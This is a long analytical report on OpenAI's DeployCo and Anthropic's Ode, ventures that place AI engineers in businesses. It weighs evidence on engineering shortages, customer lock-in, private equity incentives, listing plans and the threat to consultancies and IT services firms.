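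DeployCo accounts for most of these people. Ode has relied more on recruitment since the summer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Wall Street Journal figure of roughly 160 for Ode's engineering team in late August. That is about 60 more than The Next Web's earlier figure, and Casper could have supplied only a dozen of the additional engineers.

The sources also expected the ventures to spend most of their capital, or more than $2.7 billion, on buying services firms, but the four purchases probably cost far less. Even on the generous assumption that Fractional AI had 100 people and Northslope had 200, the four firms would have had only about 460 people in total. To spend $2.7 billion on them, the ventures would have had to pay an average of almost $6 million per person, more than 30 times the median advertised salary for a forward deployed engineer.

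A buyer also pays for a firm's clients, managers and reputation, so the price per person can be far higher than a salary. Still, $6 million per person would be an extraordinary price for consultancies two to four years old. It is much more likely that most of the money remained available for other purchases, hiring and running costs. The sources gave no deadline, so their expectation could still prove correct if the ventures buy larger firms later.

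No price is public for any of the ventures' acquisitions. The Information reported that DeployCo had used some of its $4 billion to buy firms, according to The State of AI's summary, but not how much. That money may not have paid for Tomoro, because OpenAI wrote that it had itself agreed to acquire the firm, and both law firms also named OpenAI as the buyer. OpenAI could have paid with its own cash or shares and then placed Tomoro inside DeployCo, which would have used little or none of the outside investors' money.

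Buying a firm provides a working team sooner than recruiting the same number of engineers, but the buyer may pay a large premium for people who later leave. Outsiders cannot calculate whether buying these teams cost less, because what the ventures paid and how much of it depended on staff staying are not public. They would also need to know how many staff remained after a year or two, and the oldest purchase is only seven months old.

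## The view that businesses need engineers to make AI useful

The labs and their investors say they are buying services firms because too few people know how to make AI useful to a business. They argue that AI models can already do far more than companies get out of them. OpenAI's *How enterprises are scaling AI from curiosity to compounding impact* (2026) uses the term "capability gap" for this difference. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, told Axios in May that there was "a big gap" between what AI could do and the value the market was getting from it. DeployCo's Arnaud Fournier said the gap was wider than ever by July, according to Zhao.

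### The labs' argument

A company needs more than access to a model to make AI useful. When it launched DeployCo, OpenAI wrote that more than a million businesses had adopted its products, and that the next stage would depend on how well those businesses could deploy them. Whoever builds a model into a company's work needs to know what the model does well, where it fails, how the company keeps its records, and how its staff do their jobs.

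Few people know both, and a community bank has more trouble hiring them than a global one. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer of Anthropic, said demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". In a statement quoted by Reuters, Blackstone's Jon Gray said he hoped the venture would ease this shortage of skilled people. Ode's founders wrote in a July announcement on Hellman & Friedman's website that engineers as good as Ode's had been "effectively inaccessible for most organizations".

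OpenAI also argued that a lab benefits from employing such engineers itself, because DeployCo's engineers stay close to OpenAI's researchers and can design systems for upcoming models. An outside consultant might spend months working around a weakness that the next model doesn't have.

The last step in the argument is that buying a firm provides a trained team sooner than recruiting engineers one at a time.

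### What the engineers do, step by step

Together, OpenAI's outline of a typical job and Anthropic's example of a group of physician practices show where the special knowledge is needed. Suppose the practices want to spend less time asking insurers to approve treatments.

1. **Diagnosis.** The engineers follow some requests from start to finish and note where they get stuck. The clinicians know which insurers reject the most requests and why. The engineers know which parts of the job a model can do reliably.
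2. **Choice of workflows.** The engineers and managers pick one or two tasks, such as drafting the request. A good first task comes up often and produces something that a person can check quickly.
3. **Connection to data and controls.** The model needs the patient's record and the insurer's rules, which probably sit in different systems. The engineers connect them and limit what the model can see and do. It might be able to write a request but not send one until a clinician has approved it.
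4. **Testing.** The engineers run the system on old requests whose outcomes the practices already know. They count the errors, look for patterns in them and change the design.
5. **Use.** Staff start using the system inside their existing software. If checking a draft takes longer than writing one, they will stop using it, and the engineers will have to change it.
6. **Upkeep.** Insurers change their rules and labs replace their models, so someone has to repeat the tests and repair what no longer works. Anthropic said its venture would support customers "over the long term".

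Many IT firms can connect the systems, which is mostly ordinary software work. Choosing the tasks and testing the results depend more on experience with AI models, because a model can produce a convincing but wrong answer. A team without that experience can build something that works in a demonstration but not know how to make it reliable.

### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The Spanish bank BBVA seems to have had this problem. Its staff had worked for several months on an AI application for analysing credit risk, the risk that a borrower will not repay. An OpenAI engineer then helped them rebuild it, and its accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%. Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, gave this account to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Zhao summarised.

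The engineer's changes included adding AI agents to check the work of other agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Suppose the first agents get 60 of every 100 cases right, and the checking agents find and correct half of the 40 errors. Accuracy then rises to 80%. If the checking agents also spoil one in ten of the answers that were already right, accuracy reaches only 74%. Checking agents are not guaranteed to improve accuracy, so the engineers have to measure both how many errors the agents correct and how many correct answers they spoil.

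BBVA's experience supports the labs' argument in one important way. The bank already had a model, data, a budget and a team that wanted the project to succeed, but it did not know how to design such a system. One engineer supplied that knowledge, and the tool's errors fell from more than 40 per 100 cases to 20.

But this is a single success described by BBVA, which has an interest in DeployCo as a founding partner. The account does not explain what counts as an accurate result, or whether the bank tested both versions on the same cases. A newer model might have produced some of the improvement. The tool still got one case in five wrong, too many for a bank to rely on it without human review, and López did not report any effect on loan losses or profits.

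BBVA is also very different from the mid-sized companies that supposedly cannot get this help. OpenAI has a multi-year programme with the bank to give ChatGPT Enterprise to all its 120,000 employees. The engineer came from OpenAI's own staff, so the case shows what a lab's engineers can do for a favoured customer, but it doesn't show what DeployCo's acquired teams will do for others.

López also said that OpenAI's people had shown the bank how to build this kind of tool. If BBVA's staff learned the method, they may not need an engineer for the next one. The shortage of expertise could therefore ease as customers learn.

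### How many businesses use AI, and how many profit

About a quarter of American businesses use AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported a Census Bureau figure of 25.0% in December, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used the same Census survey and found a figure of about 18% in the winter of 2025–26.

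The share of businesses using AI in December was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, and they now expect it to reach 28.2% within another six months. Lichtenberg wrote "another 28.2%", but the figure almost certainly includes current users, as the earlier prediction did. The ventures' engineers cannot have caused much of this growth, since there are only a few hundred of them and 7% of the 1.2 million businesses in the Census sample would be 84,000.

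Other surveys give much higher figures. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compared a Census estimate of 18% with an estimate of 78% from an Atlanta Fed survey of businesses conducted at almost the same time. The Census figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. This explains only part of the difference, because weighting the Census figure by employment raises it to just 32%, according to Bonney and colleagues. The remaining 46 points must come mainly from differences in the surveys' respondents and questions.

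However, a business counts as using AI even if it does so in only one function. Of the firms that used it, 57% did so in three or fewer functions, most often in sales and marketing. The labs' argument is about the next step, when a company changes how it works and makes more money as a result.

McKinsey has the best recent figures on profit, from a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant, and that share was also unchanged. Yet the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%.

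| Measure in McKinsey's survey | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI regularly in at least one function | 88% | 89% |
| Is scaling AI across the organisation | 38% | 44% |
| Attributes any operating profit to AI | About 37% | 37% |
| Reports a large effect on profit | About 6% | About 6% |

These results confirm that there is a gap, since 80% of respondents also said AI had made them more productive, but they do not show that better engineering would close it. Companies may have deployed AI badly, as the labs believe, or may need more time before a new system pays off. Employees may also be using the time they save in ways that do not raise profits. And if competing companies all become more efficient, they may have to cut their prices and pass the benefit to customers, which engineers could not prevent.

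Fournier's claim that the gap has never been wider is hard to use as evidence either way, because the gap widens whenever a lab releases a better model, even if every customer is using AI better than a year earlier. Companies need to know how much a particular improvement would be worth to them, which does not depend on the most a model could do.

### Whether engineers are what businesses lack

The Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months what was stopping them, and they could choose more than one reason. The table below covers North Carolina, whose Department of Commerce published the full list of reasons. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that businesses there answered much as businesses did nationally. The last column is an assessment of whether a visiting engineer could help.

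| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share | Could an engineer help? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not apply to the business | 63% | Only if the business is mistaken |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | Yes |
| Privacy or security | 22% | Often, by limiting what the model can see |
| The technology is not mature enough | 13% | Sometimes, with better design and testing |
| It is too expensive | 7% | Rarely, since the engineer costs money too |
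| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | Yes |

Few of these businesses thought they were short of skilled staff. Most had not adopted AI because they saw no use for it. Some are probably wrong, and an owner who knows little about AI is not well placed to judge. Still, not every business without AI wants an engineer's help to adopt it.

This is weaker evidence about the ventures' likely customers. Most American employers are very small, and only around 10% of the businesses sampled answered the national survey. Companies also tend to notice they lack engineers only after starting a project, as BBVA did, so a question for businesses with no plans will miss many of the firms the labs have in mind.

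The answers from businesses that use AI give the labs' case more support. In North Carolina, 63% of these businesses had made no operational changes to support AI, 16% had introduced new workflows and 1% had hired new staff. Most had not attempted the kind of redesign that the ventures sell. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly and invested more in their operations to support it tended to perform better commercially. This is only a correlation, however, and successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

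McKinsey's survey gives some support to the claim about mid-sized firms. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Among those from smaller organisations, it stayed at 22%. A lack of engineers could explain the difference, but so could a lack of work for the agents to do. A system that costs $500,000 to build and saves $10 per document recovers its cost after 50,000 documents. A large bank might process that many in a few weeks, while a small one might take several years. Engineers would change this calculation only if they could reuse most of the system elsewhere, as Anthropic hopes to do with its templates.

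DeployCo may not do much for smaller companies at first. American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* describes DeployCo's intended customers as large organisations. Zhao wrote that in July it was still choosing its first customers and planned to favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. Ode's focus on mid-sized businesses fits the argument about scarcity much better.

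Cost is a separate obstacle, and it grows with use. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Among the 6% with the largest gains, 18% had limited their use of coding agents for this reason, compared with 6% of the others. An engineer can reduce the cost of a task by using a cheaper model or fewer steps. But people may use AI more after a successful project, so the total bill can still rise.

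Companies may also become better at doing the work themselves. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, wrote that many business leaders used to assume that AI was beyond their technology teams, and now ask what those teams would need to build it. The labs' progress therefore weakens part of their argument, because better models increase what a company could do with AI but also reduce the skill and labour needed to do it.

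### Whether buying firms relieves the shortage

Even if engineers are scarce, buying the firms that employ them does not increase their number. Tomoro's 150 people were already helping businesses use AI before OpenAI agreed to buy the firm, and the purchase gives OpenAI control over where they work next. Customers as a whole gain only if the venture trains more people, gives its engineers more useful projects or lets them reuse what they have built. Gray's promise to increase the number of skilled "implementation partners" depends on hiring and training after a purchase.

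The labs and other technology companies may account for much of the demand for forward deployed engineers, so the steep rise in job postings and the high salaries don't show that a typical mid-sized company would profit from hiring one.

Buying firms was probably faster than hiring engineers, but by less than OpenAI suggested when it promised Tomoro's engineers "from day one", because that deal could not close for months. Ode's recruitment since the summer also shows that a venture can hire once it has experienced people to lead the new staff.

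### The obstacles inside a company

Emergence Capital, a DeployCo investor, argues in *The Deployment Era Is Here* that the deployment gap is mainly "an organizational problem" and that solving it takes people who understand both the technology and the organisation. When OpenAI announced partnerships with four consulting firms, it similarly wrote that real impact also takes agreement among a company's leaders and help for staff in changing how they work. Anthropic's planned venture with Hg would send consultants as well as engineers into European companies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026).

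McKinsey's survey is also consistent with this view. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents with the largest gains said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. They were also twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and a defined way of measuring results. More of them had organised their scattered data into a consistent structure, similar to what Palantir calls an ontology. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the survey's contributors, concluded that the limiting factor was increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

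McKinsey has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells advice on organisational change and has invested in DeployCo. The group with the largest gains also included only 92 people, who judged their own organisations' success. Still, the difference in workflow redesign is far too large to be due to sampling chance, and it makes sense that a system saves little money if everyone keeps working as before.

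Engineers can do some of this work, such as designing a new workflow with the people who will use it and organising data that a company already has. But they cannot recover records that nobody kept, settle a dispute between two departments or make a manager give up a familiar process. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the Journal that the labs lacked the access to boards and senior executives that such changes require. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

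The labs are therefore right that many companies need help, and BBVA's experience suggests that a good engineer can sometimes provide it quickly. The surveys give much less support to the idea that a shortage of engineers is the main obstacle. Many companies need someone with the authority to change how they operate, and a private equity firm has that authority over the companies it controls.

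## The view that the ventures buy customers

A private equity firm's authority over its companies can also help a lab sell to them. Some investors and analysts think this is the main reason the ventures exist. They think the engineers matter less for the fees they earn than for the sales that follow, because a company that has built its work around a lab's models keeps paying to run them. *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) called the goal "the long tie-in".

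The argument begins with how similar the leading models have become. When DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope in July, Axios wrote that labs were finding it harder to win on model performance alone. If two models do a job about equally well, a company has little reason to resist the one its owner recommends. Axios had pointed out in March that labs could reach companies much faster through the private equity firms that own them than by approaching each one separately. OpenAI says that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners "sponsor" more than 2,000 businesses. It does not define the word, and consultancies rarely own their clients, so it is unclear how many of these businesses the partners control.

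The similarity of the models can be overstated. Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and credits the growth to Claude Code and to Claude Cowork, a tool for office work. Anthropic announced its venture five weeks into the last of those quarters, so the venture can have contributed almost nothing to that growth. Businesses were evidently choosing Claude without a private equity firm's encouragement. The argument fits OpenAI better. In Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), Vinn and Hu described business customers as an area where Anthropic had historically been stronger.

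### How a services contract leads to model sales

Citrin Cooperman, an accounting firm in Blackstone's portfolio, pays Ode a fixed fee. Ode's engineers are mapping how the firm's auditors work so that AI agents can take over some of the steps. Once the agents are running, every document they read costs money, because labs charge by the amount of text their models process. These payments continue after the engineers leave, and they grow if the firm gives the agents more work. If the agents run on Claude, the payments are revenue for Anthropic. Anthropic shares Ode's profits with the other owners but keeps its own revenue from Claude, so it can benefit from a project on which Ode only breaks even.

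Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026) illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. The venture capital firm supposes that an engineer costs $400,000 a year and leads customers to spend $5 million a year on a lab's models. At an assumed profit margin of 50% to 70%, the lab would earn $2.5 million to $3.5 million from that spending. It could then provide the engineer for free and still be more than $2 million ahead. It would break even if the customers spent only $570,000 to $800,000 a year. An independent services firm has no model sales, so its profit has to come from what it charges for the engineer's work.

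The margin is plausible. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, which leaves 52 cents before other costs. The $5 million a year per engineer looks too high for many of Ode's clients. At Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, Ode's engineers work in teams of three on a home-security business with cameras that recognise familiar faces. At that rate, one team would imply $15 million a year in model use. Before the venture, Chamberlain expected the business to bring in at most $160 million a year, so model use alone would have cost more than 9% of its revenue. But a team of three would pay for itself with a much smaller bill, about $1.7 million to $2.4 million a year at Activant's margins.

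This view depends on clients staying with the same lab. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group's AI unit told Reuters that there was a race "to lock in as much enterprise, as many desks as possible", and that switching becomes much harder once a company has a customised model in its systems. But Ode's terms are looser than this suggests. Its clients generally own the software it builds for them and can resell it without paying royalties, according to Le Fil IA. Anthropic's own engineering team, by contrast, tries to keep ownership of what it builds and license it to customers, and some companies have refused those terms. If Anthropic had set up Ode mainly to lock customers in, it would probably have insisted on the stricter terms there too.

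### Whether the guarantee pays for access

Activant also argued that a shortage of engineers cannot explain why OpenAI promised investors 17.5% a year. A lab that only wanted faster installation could have tripled its own engineering team and worked through systems integrators, which would probably have cost less. Activant's explanation is "captive distribution", a group of buyers that a lab can reach through their owners, which would make the high return a sales expense.

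Buying customers this way might be reasonable. If DeployCo earned nothing and OpenAI had to pay the guaranteed $700 million a year itself, without compounding, the cost would be $350,000 a year for each of the 2,000 businesses. At Activant's margins, OpenAI would recover its money if each business spent $500,000 to $700,000 a year on its models. If only one in ten became a customer, each would have to spend $5 million to $7 million. PitchBook (2026) credits Anthropic with more than 1,000 customers worth over $1 million a year each, so $500,000 to $700,000 is realistic for a large company, but $5 million to $7 million would be a lot to expect. The calculation also overstates the benefit of the deal, because some of these businesses would have bought from OpenAI anyway.

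OpenAI's own explanation is that the private equity firms bring "deep, repeatable experience" in changing how companies operate. Many customers do need that kind of help. On an August earnings call, TPG (2026) said that DeployCo had begun working with Conservice, a TPG portfolio company that manages utility bills, to automate the intake of bills and the handling of unusual ones. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, said that the partnership was "already unlocking value in our portfolio" but gave no figures for Conservice. The firms probably do have this experience, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would have to guarantee a return to get it when it could have paid for advice.

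DeployCo's $4 billion is also a small sum for OpenAI, less than 4% of the $110 billion of new investment that OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February. This reply supports the critics' case more than OpenAI's, because it suggests that the investors were supplying something besides money. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it needed three things to meet demand, "compute, distribution, and capital".

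A better objection is that a guarantee is an odd way to pay for customers, since the investors get the minimum whether or not they bring any. A commission on sales would give them a stronger reason to try, and the contracts may include something similar. Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, quotes TechCrunch as reporting that both ventures get "preferred sales access" to the investors' companies, and that the investors "capture more value from any resulting contracts". Neither venture has published its contracts, so it is unclear what the preferred access involves.

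As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic attracted Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman without offering a guarantee, so access to portfolio companies did not always require the 17.5% that OpenAI offered. OpenAI may have had to pay more because it was behind with business customers, or because its investors doubted that DeployCo would make money. Reuters reported that OpenAI was also offering them early access to its newest models. The guarantee is good evidence that OpenAI badly wanted these particular investors, most likely because of their companies, but it may also partly have compensated them for a risky investment.

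### Why the private equity firms joined

Private equity firms had their own reasons to join, which makes it less likely that the labs simply paid them to. The Information reported that the firms had been facing questions at the Milken Institute's annual investment conference in May about what they would do with overvalued software companies and when they would return cash to their backers. News of the ventures gave them a more positive subject to discuss. In March, people in the industry had told Reuters that buyout firms were under pressure from their own investors to show a clearer AI strategy.

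AI threatens some of the companies that private-equity firms own, but the damage could be limited, judging by TPG's figures. Its president, Todd Sisitsky, said that about 5% of the fund with the most exposure was in companies that AI had put in difficulty. He considered three-quarters of the software holdings in TPG's main buyout business extremely well positioned. TPG was speaking to its shareholders and had an incentive to reassure them, but it had reported the same category of troubled companies a quarter earlier and had not added any since.

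The private equity firms also need to sell the companies they own. Sisitsky said proceeds from these sales had fallen about 46% across the industry in a quarter. A company that uses AI to cut costs or find new revenue should sell for more, and Le Fil IA reported that private equity firms were counting on AI to raise profits even at companies that were hard to resell. Chamberlain now expects its new business to earn $500 million a year by 2030, about three times the old maximum. If that forecast is roughly right, Blackstone stands to gain much more from Chamberlain than from its share of Ode's fee.

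Thoma Bravo and at least one other private equity firm turned down both ventures. Two people told Reuters that the reasons included a loss of flexibility and doubts about profits. Thoma Bravo also noted that many of its companies were already using AI tools. The labs can evidently sell to such companies without giving their owner a stake, so they probably gained faster sales and the owner's recommendation from the firms that did join.

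### The plans to sell shares

Both labs wanted to show strong business revenue before selling shares to the public. Two people told Reuters in March that the ventures would allow "clearer segment reporting", meaning separate figures for this part of the business, which could help the labs explain themselves to new shareholders.

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale on 1 June, and PitchBook says that OpenAI filed on 8 June. Each filing came exactly four weeks after the lab announced its venture, which fits the view that the ventures were meant to help the listings. But companies take months to prepare these documents, and by June neither venture had had time to earn much. Anthropic also already had many business customers, who provided 80% of its recurring revenue according to PitchBook. If the ventures helped the listings, they had to do so by raising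 expectations of future growth.

Anthropic made its registration public on 26 October. It plans to list on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, and Parekh wrote that some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic warned in the filing that its revenue growth would slow, possibly by a lot. A new way to reach mid-sized companies is useful to a business that has to warn future shareholders about slower growth.

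Parekh wrote that OpenAI's listing was now expected in 2027. The delay gives DeployCo a better chance of helping the listing, because OpenAI may have a year or more of DeployCo's results to show. OpenAI's chief financial officer told investors in August that its business sales had overtaken its consumer sales. Zhao described business customers as essential to meeting OpenAI's revenue targets, paying for its computing and eventually satisfying the stock market. The listing is therefore a more convincing motive for OpenAI than for Anthropic, though both labs would want more business customers even if they planned to stay private.

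### Who the clients are

Ode provides the best evidence on whether the ventures depend on their investors' companies as clients. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode had several dozen clients, according to Le Fil IA's November summary. Ode's investors owned roughly half of them, including at least six owned by Blackstone.

Half is a large share to come from the investors' portfolios, because Ode's investors own only a tiny fraction of the world's mid-sized companies, and a services firm that found its clients without their help would have very few from those portfolios. Their ownership clearly brings in business. But a new firm usually starts with clients who already know it, and Fractional AI had worked for Blackstone's companies before Anthropic's venture bought it. Ode might have had many of these clients even if its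 only aim had been to put scarce engineers to work. The other half of the list shows that Ode can also sell to companies its investors do not own, which fits the launch announcement. GIC's copy quoted Jon Gray on serving businesses "in our portfolio and beyond". PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) relayed in August that Ode still planned to expand well outside private equity. If it does, the share of its clients that its investors own should fall over the next year or two.

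There is no sign that portfolio companies have to use either venture. MarketScale wrote that Ode's backers would send it their companies as potential customers. A private equity firm that forced a company to buy a poor service would lower the value of a company it hopes to sell. The largest investors also haven't committed to a single AI company. TPG owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the week Anthropic announced its venture, The Information mentioned reports of another AI partnership, between Google, Blackstone and the private equity firm KKR.

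Much less is known about DeployCo's clients. One, Conservice, belongs to the investor TPG, and another, BBVA, is itself an investor, but neither company has said how many other clients have such ties. DeployCo plans to start with OpenAI's long-standing customers, which is odd if the aim is to win new ones, although existing customers could also spend more.

The services firms that the ventures bought probably brought few customers over from rival labs, since only Fractional AI is known to have given up a partnership with a rival lab.

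Neither lab appears to have published what the ventures' clients spend on its models. The amount is probably still small for Anthropic. Even if each of Ode's roughly 160 engineers produced the $5 million a year that Activant imagined, the total would be $800 million. Anthropic showed investors third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so Ode's clients would account for little more than 1%. That share could grow as engineers move on to new clients and earlier clients keep paying.

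## The view that the labs will take work from consultancies and IT services firms

DeployCo and Ode do work that companies could otherwise hire consultancies or IT services firms to do, and some analysts expect the labs to take a lot of it. Das (2026) reported in *For Indian IT, OpenAI, Anthropic may redraw enterprise tech battle lines* that analysts considered the labs' move the most serious structural threat to IT services since the growth of offshore outsourcing in the late 1990s.

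This view often combines two different threats. DeployCo and Ode could win projects that would otherwise have gone to a firm like Accenture. AI could also reduce the hours of work that clients need to pay for, because a model can do tasks that people used to do, such as writing code or processing invoices. Services firms would lose those hours even if neither venture existed. Most of the evidence so far is about this loss of hours rather than competition from the ventures.

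### Why the labs might win the work

The labs know their own models best, and they know before anyone else what the next ones will do. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic expand services push, signaling new phase in enterprise AI race* (2026), thinks labs can also improve their models by seeing customers' needs and ways of working firsthand. But the labs' advantage is limited, because the staff of the firms that the ventures bought became good at installing AI models while working outside the labs, and a consultancy's engineers can learn to do it too.

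Selling the model and its installation together could be a bigger advantage. Shah said the labs wanted to become a "one-stop shop". Activant imagined a lab giving away its engineers' time. A consultancy could not compete with that for long, because it has no model sales to cover the cost. There is no sign that either venture has done this, and Citrin Cooperman pays Ode a fee.

The analysts' worst case, as Das described it, is that OpenAI and Anthropic become the "control layer" for their customers' operations. If a bank used OpenAI's software to handle loan applications, for example, the software would send most steps to AI agents and a few to people. The bank could then hire whichever services firm would do those few steps most cheaply, and the firm would lose its say in how the whole process works.

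The ventures are also buying small specialists that larger services firms might have bought or hired. Reuters suggested in May that the labs could consolidate a fragmented market of small consulting and IT firms. Yugal Joshi, a partner at the research firm Everest Group, told Das that the labs would also poach senior people from services firms, as cloud companies did when they expanded their own services. So far the ventures have bought four firms with a few hundred people in total, which leaves many for others to buy. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services firm, was looking for AI acquisitions in August, according to Reuters' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026).

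### How AI cuts the hours that firms can bill

Outsourcers have traditionally charged by the hour and employed many junior staff under a few senior ones. Phil Fersht, who runs HFS Research, told Das that the labs' move "strikes at the core economic engine" of such companies, the money they make from "large labour pyramids". AI tools weaken this business whoever installs them, though Fersht was talking about the labs' services.

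Clients of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, want the same work for 25% to 30% less, its chief executive Sandeep Kalra told Reuters. The effect on profit depends on how much labour AI saves. If an outsourcer charges $10 million for a contract, spends $8 million on staff and agrees to a 25% discount, it has to cut staff costs by $2.5 million, or about 31%, to earn the same profit.

| | Before the discount | AI cuts staff costs by 25% | AI cuts staff costs by 10% |
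|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Staff costs | $8 million | $6 million | $7.2 million |
| Profit | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |

The outsourcer loses a quarter of its profit if AI saves as much labour as the client assumes, and almost all of it if AI saves much less. Either way, the firm has to find $2.5 million of new work to keep its revenue from falling. Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, said some rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption that productivity would rise by 70% to 80% over five to seven years. Tech Mahindra had decided not to take that risk.

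HCLTech, another large Indian firm, expects AI companies to reduce traditional IT services revenue by 2% to 3% a year, according to Das. ANI's *AI Disruption Risks for IT Firms* (2026) reported that the broker Kotak estimated in June that businesses' adoption of generative AI could cost the industry 3% to 3.5% a year for three years. That compounds to about 9% or 10%. Kotak was writing about the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was better at software engineering than earlier models. Kotak also thought Anthropic's data-retention requirements and the cost of using the model could slow adoption.

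The Indian IT industry has annual revenue of about $315 billion, so Kotak's estimate implies a loss of roughly $9 billion to $11 billion in the first year. The ventures could not take nearly that much. If they had 1,000 engineers between them, which is probably too many, and each took $500,000 of work a year from Indian firms, the loss would be $500 million, or about 5% of Kotak's lower figure.

The ventures can also speed up the loss of hours. If a company had outsourced a job like Conservice's intake of utility bills and DeployCo then automated it, the outsourcer could lose the work even though DeployCo never bid for the contract. Another installer might have automated the job a year or two later, in which case DeployCo would mainly have made the loss happen sooner.

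### How share prices moved

Services firms' shares fell on 11 May, when OpenAI launched DeployCo. Accenture lost nearly 3%, Infosys about 4% and Cognizant about 5%, according to the stock-news site Parameter. A general market fall cannot explain these losses, because the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 0.2% to a record that day (*Stock Market Update*, 2026).

The fall in Accenture's shares cut its market value by about $3 billion, nearly as much as DeployCo had raised from all its investors. The 150 people at Tomoro could not take enough work from Accenture to justify a drop of that size. Shareholders were presumably thinking about what the labs might do over many years, or about AI in general.

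Indian shares fell the next day. Monnappa, Misra and Kashyap (2026) reported that the Nifty IT index of ten Indian IT companies lost 3.6% and reached its lowest level since May 2023, with TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro down between 2.5% and 4%. They connected the fall with OpenAI's announcement, but investors had other worries:

- The bank HSBC wrote that day that the largest Indian IT firms had mostly missed expectations for the March quarter. It added that heavy spending on AI could be "crowding out" demand for traditional IT services.
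- The rupee was at a record low and oil was expensive, with no success in talks to end the war with Iran.
- American inflation figures were due later in the day. Outlook Business' *Nifty IT index hits 3-year low amid AI disruption fears* pointed out that higher American interest rates could lead clients there to spend less on technology.

Indian IT shares fell for a fourth session on 14 May, and HDFC Sky's *Infosys, Persistent And Tech Mahindra Lead IT Decline* (2026) again mentioned DeployCo.

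It is harder to see an effect from Anthropic's announcement on 4 May. Accenture's shares stood at $173.63 the next day, when Reuters reported the talks to buy services firms. That was their lowest price since April 2020, according to Trading Economics' *Accenture Stock Price Hits 6-year Low* (2026), even though the S&P 500 gained 0.81% that day (FactSet, 2026). But Accenture had lost 12.5% over four weeks, almost all of it before the announcement. On 11 May it traded at $172.46, less than 1% below its price on 5 May, so most of the fall after DeployCo's launch reversed a small recovery.

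A much bigger fall came on 13 May, when Accenture was down 7.9% by mid-afternoon while the S&P 500 rose. *Stock Market Update* (2026) noted that there was hardly any company news to explain it. The fall could have been a delayed reaction to DeployCo, but the timing doesn't prove it. The shares rose the next day after Accenture announced a federal partnership with OpenAI, according to Benzinga's *Accenture Expands Federal AI Push With OpenAI* (2026).

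Investors were selling Indian IT shares because of AI well before the ventures existed. The Nifty IT index lost 6.4% in one week in February, which Sethuraman (2026) linked to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6. By 12 May it had lost 25.4% since the start of the year, while the wider Nifty 50 had lost 9.7%. The IT index's loss for the year had narrowed to 18% by 11 August, according to Semafor's *India's IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026). The index therefore rose by about 10% between those dates, while DeployCo agreed to buy Northslope and Ode hired more engineers. It would probably have kept falling if the ventures had been investors' main fear.

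### Large Western consultancies

Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the new company put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. This description fits OpenAI better, because the largest consultancies often do not serve the mid-sized organisations that Ode is meant for.

Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey nevertheless invested in DeployCo. Axios offered the cynical interpretation that OpenAI had persuaded them to help pay for "their own disintermediation", meaning the loss of their place between the lab and the client. The three firms may have judged that the labs would enter the business anyway, and preferred to own a share of a competitor.

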